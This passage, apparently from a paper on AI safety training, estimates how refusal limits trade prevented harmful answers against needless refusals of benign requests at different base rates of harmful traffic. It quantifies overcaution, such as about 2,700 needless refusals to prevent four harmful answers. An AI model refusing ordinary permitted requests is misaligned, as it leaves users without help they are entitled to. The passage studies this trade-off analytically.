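How conservative to be also depends on how often harmful requests arise. Suppose Han's rates held for a service that receives 100,000 requests, one in a thousand of them harmful. Compared with training without limits, the corrected limits would prevent about four harmful answers and add about 2,700 needless refusals. If half of the requests were harmful, the limits would prevent about 2,050 harmful answers and add 1,350 refusals. Ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals, because the benign test prompts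 were chosen to look risky. When half of the requests are harmful, the limits are worthwhile even if a harmful answer is no worse than a needless refusal. When one in a thousand is harmful, they are worthwhile only if a harmful answer is several hundred times worse.
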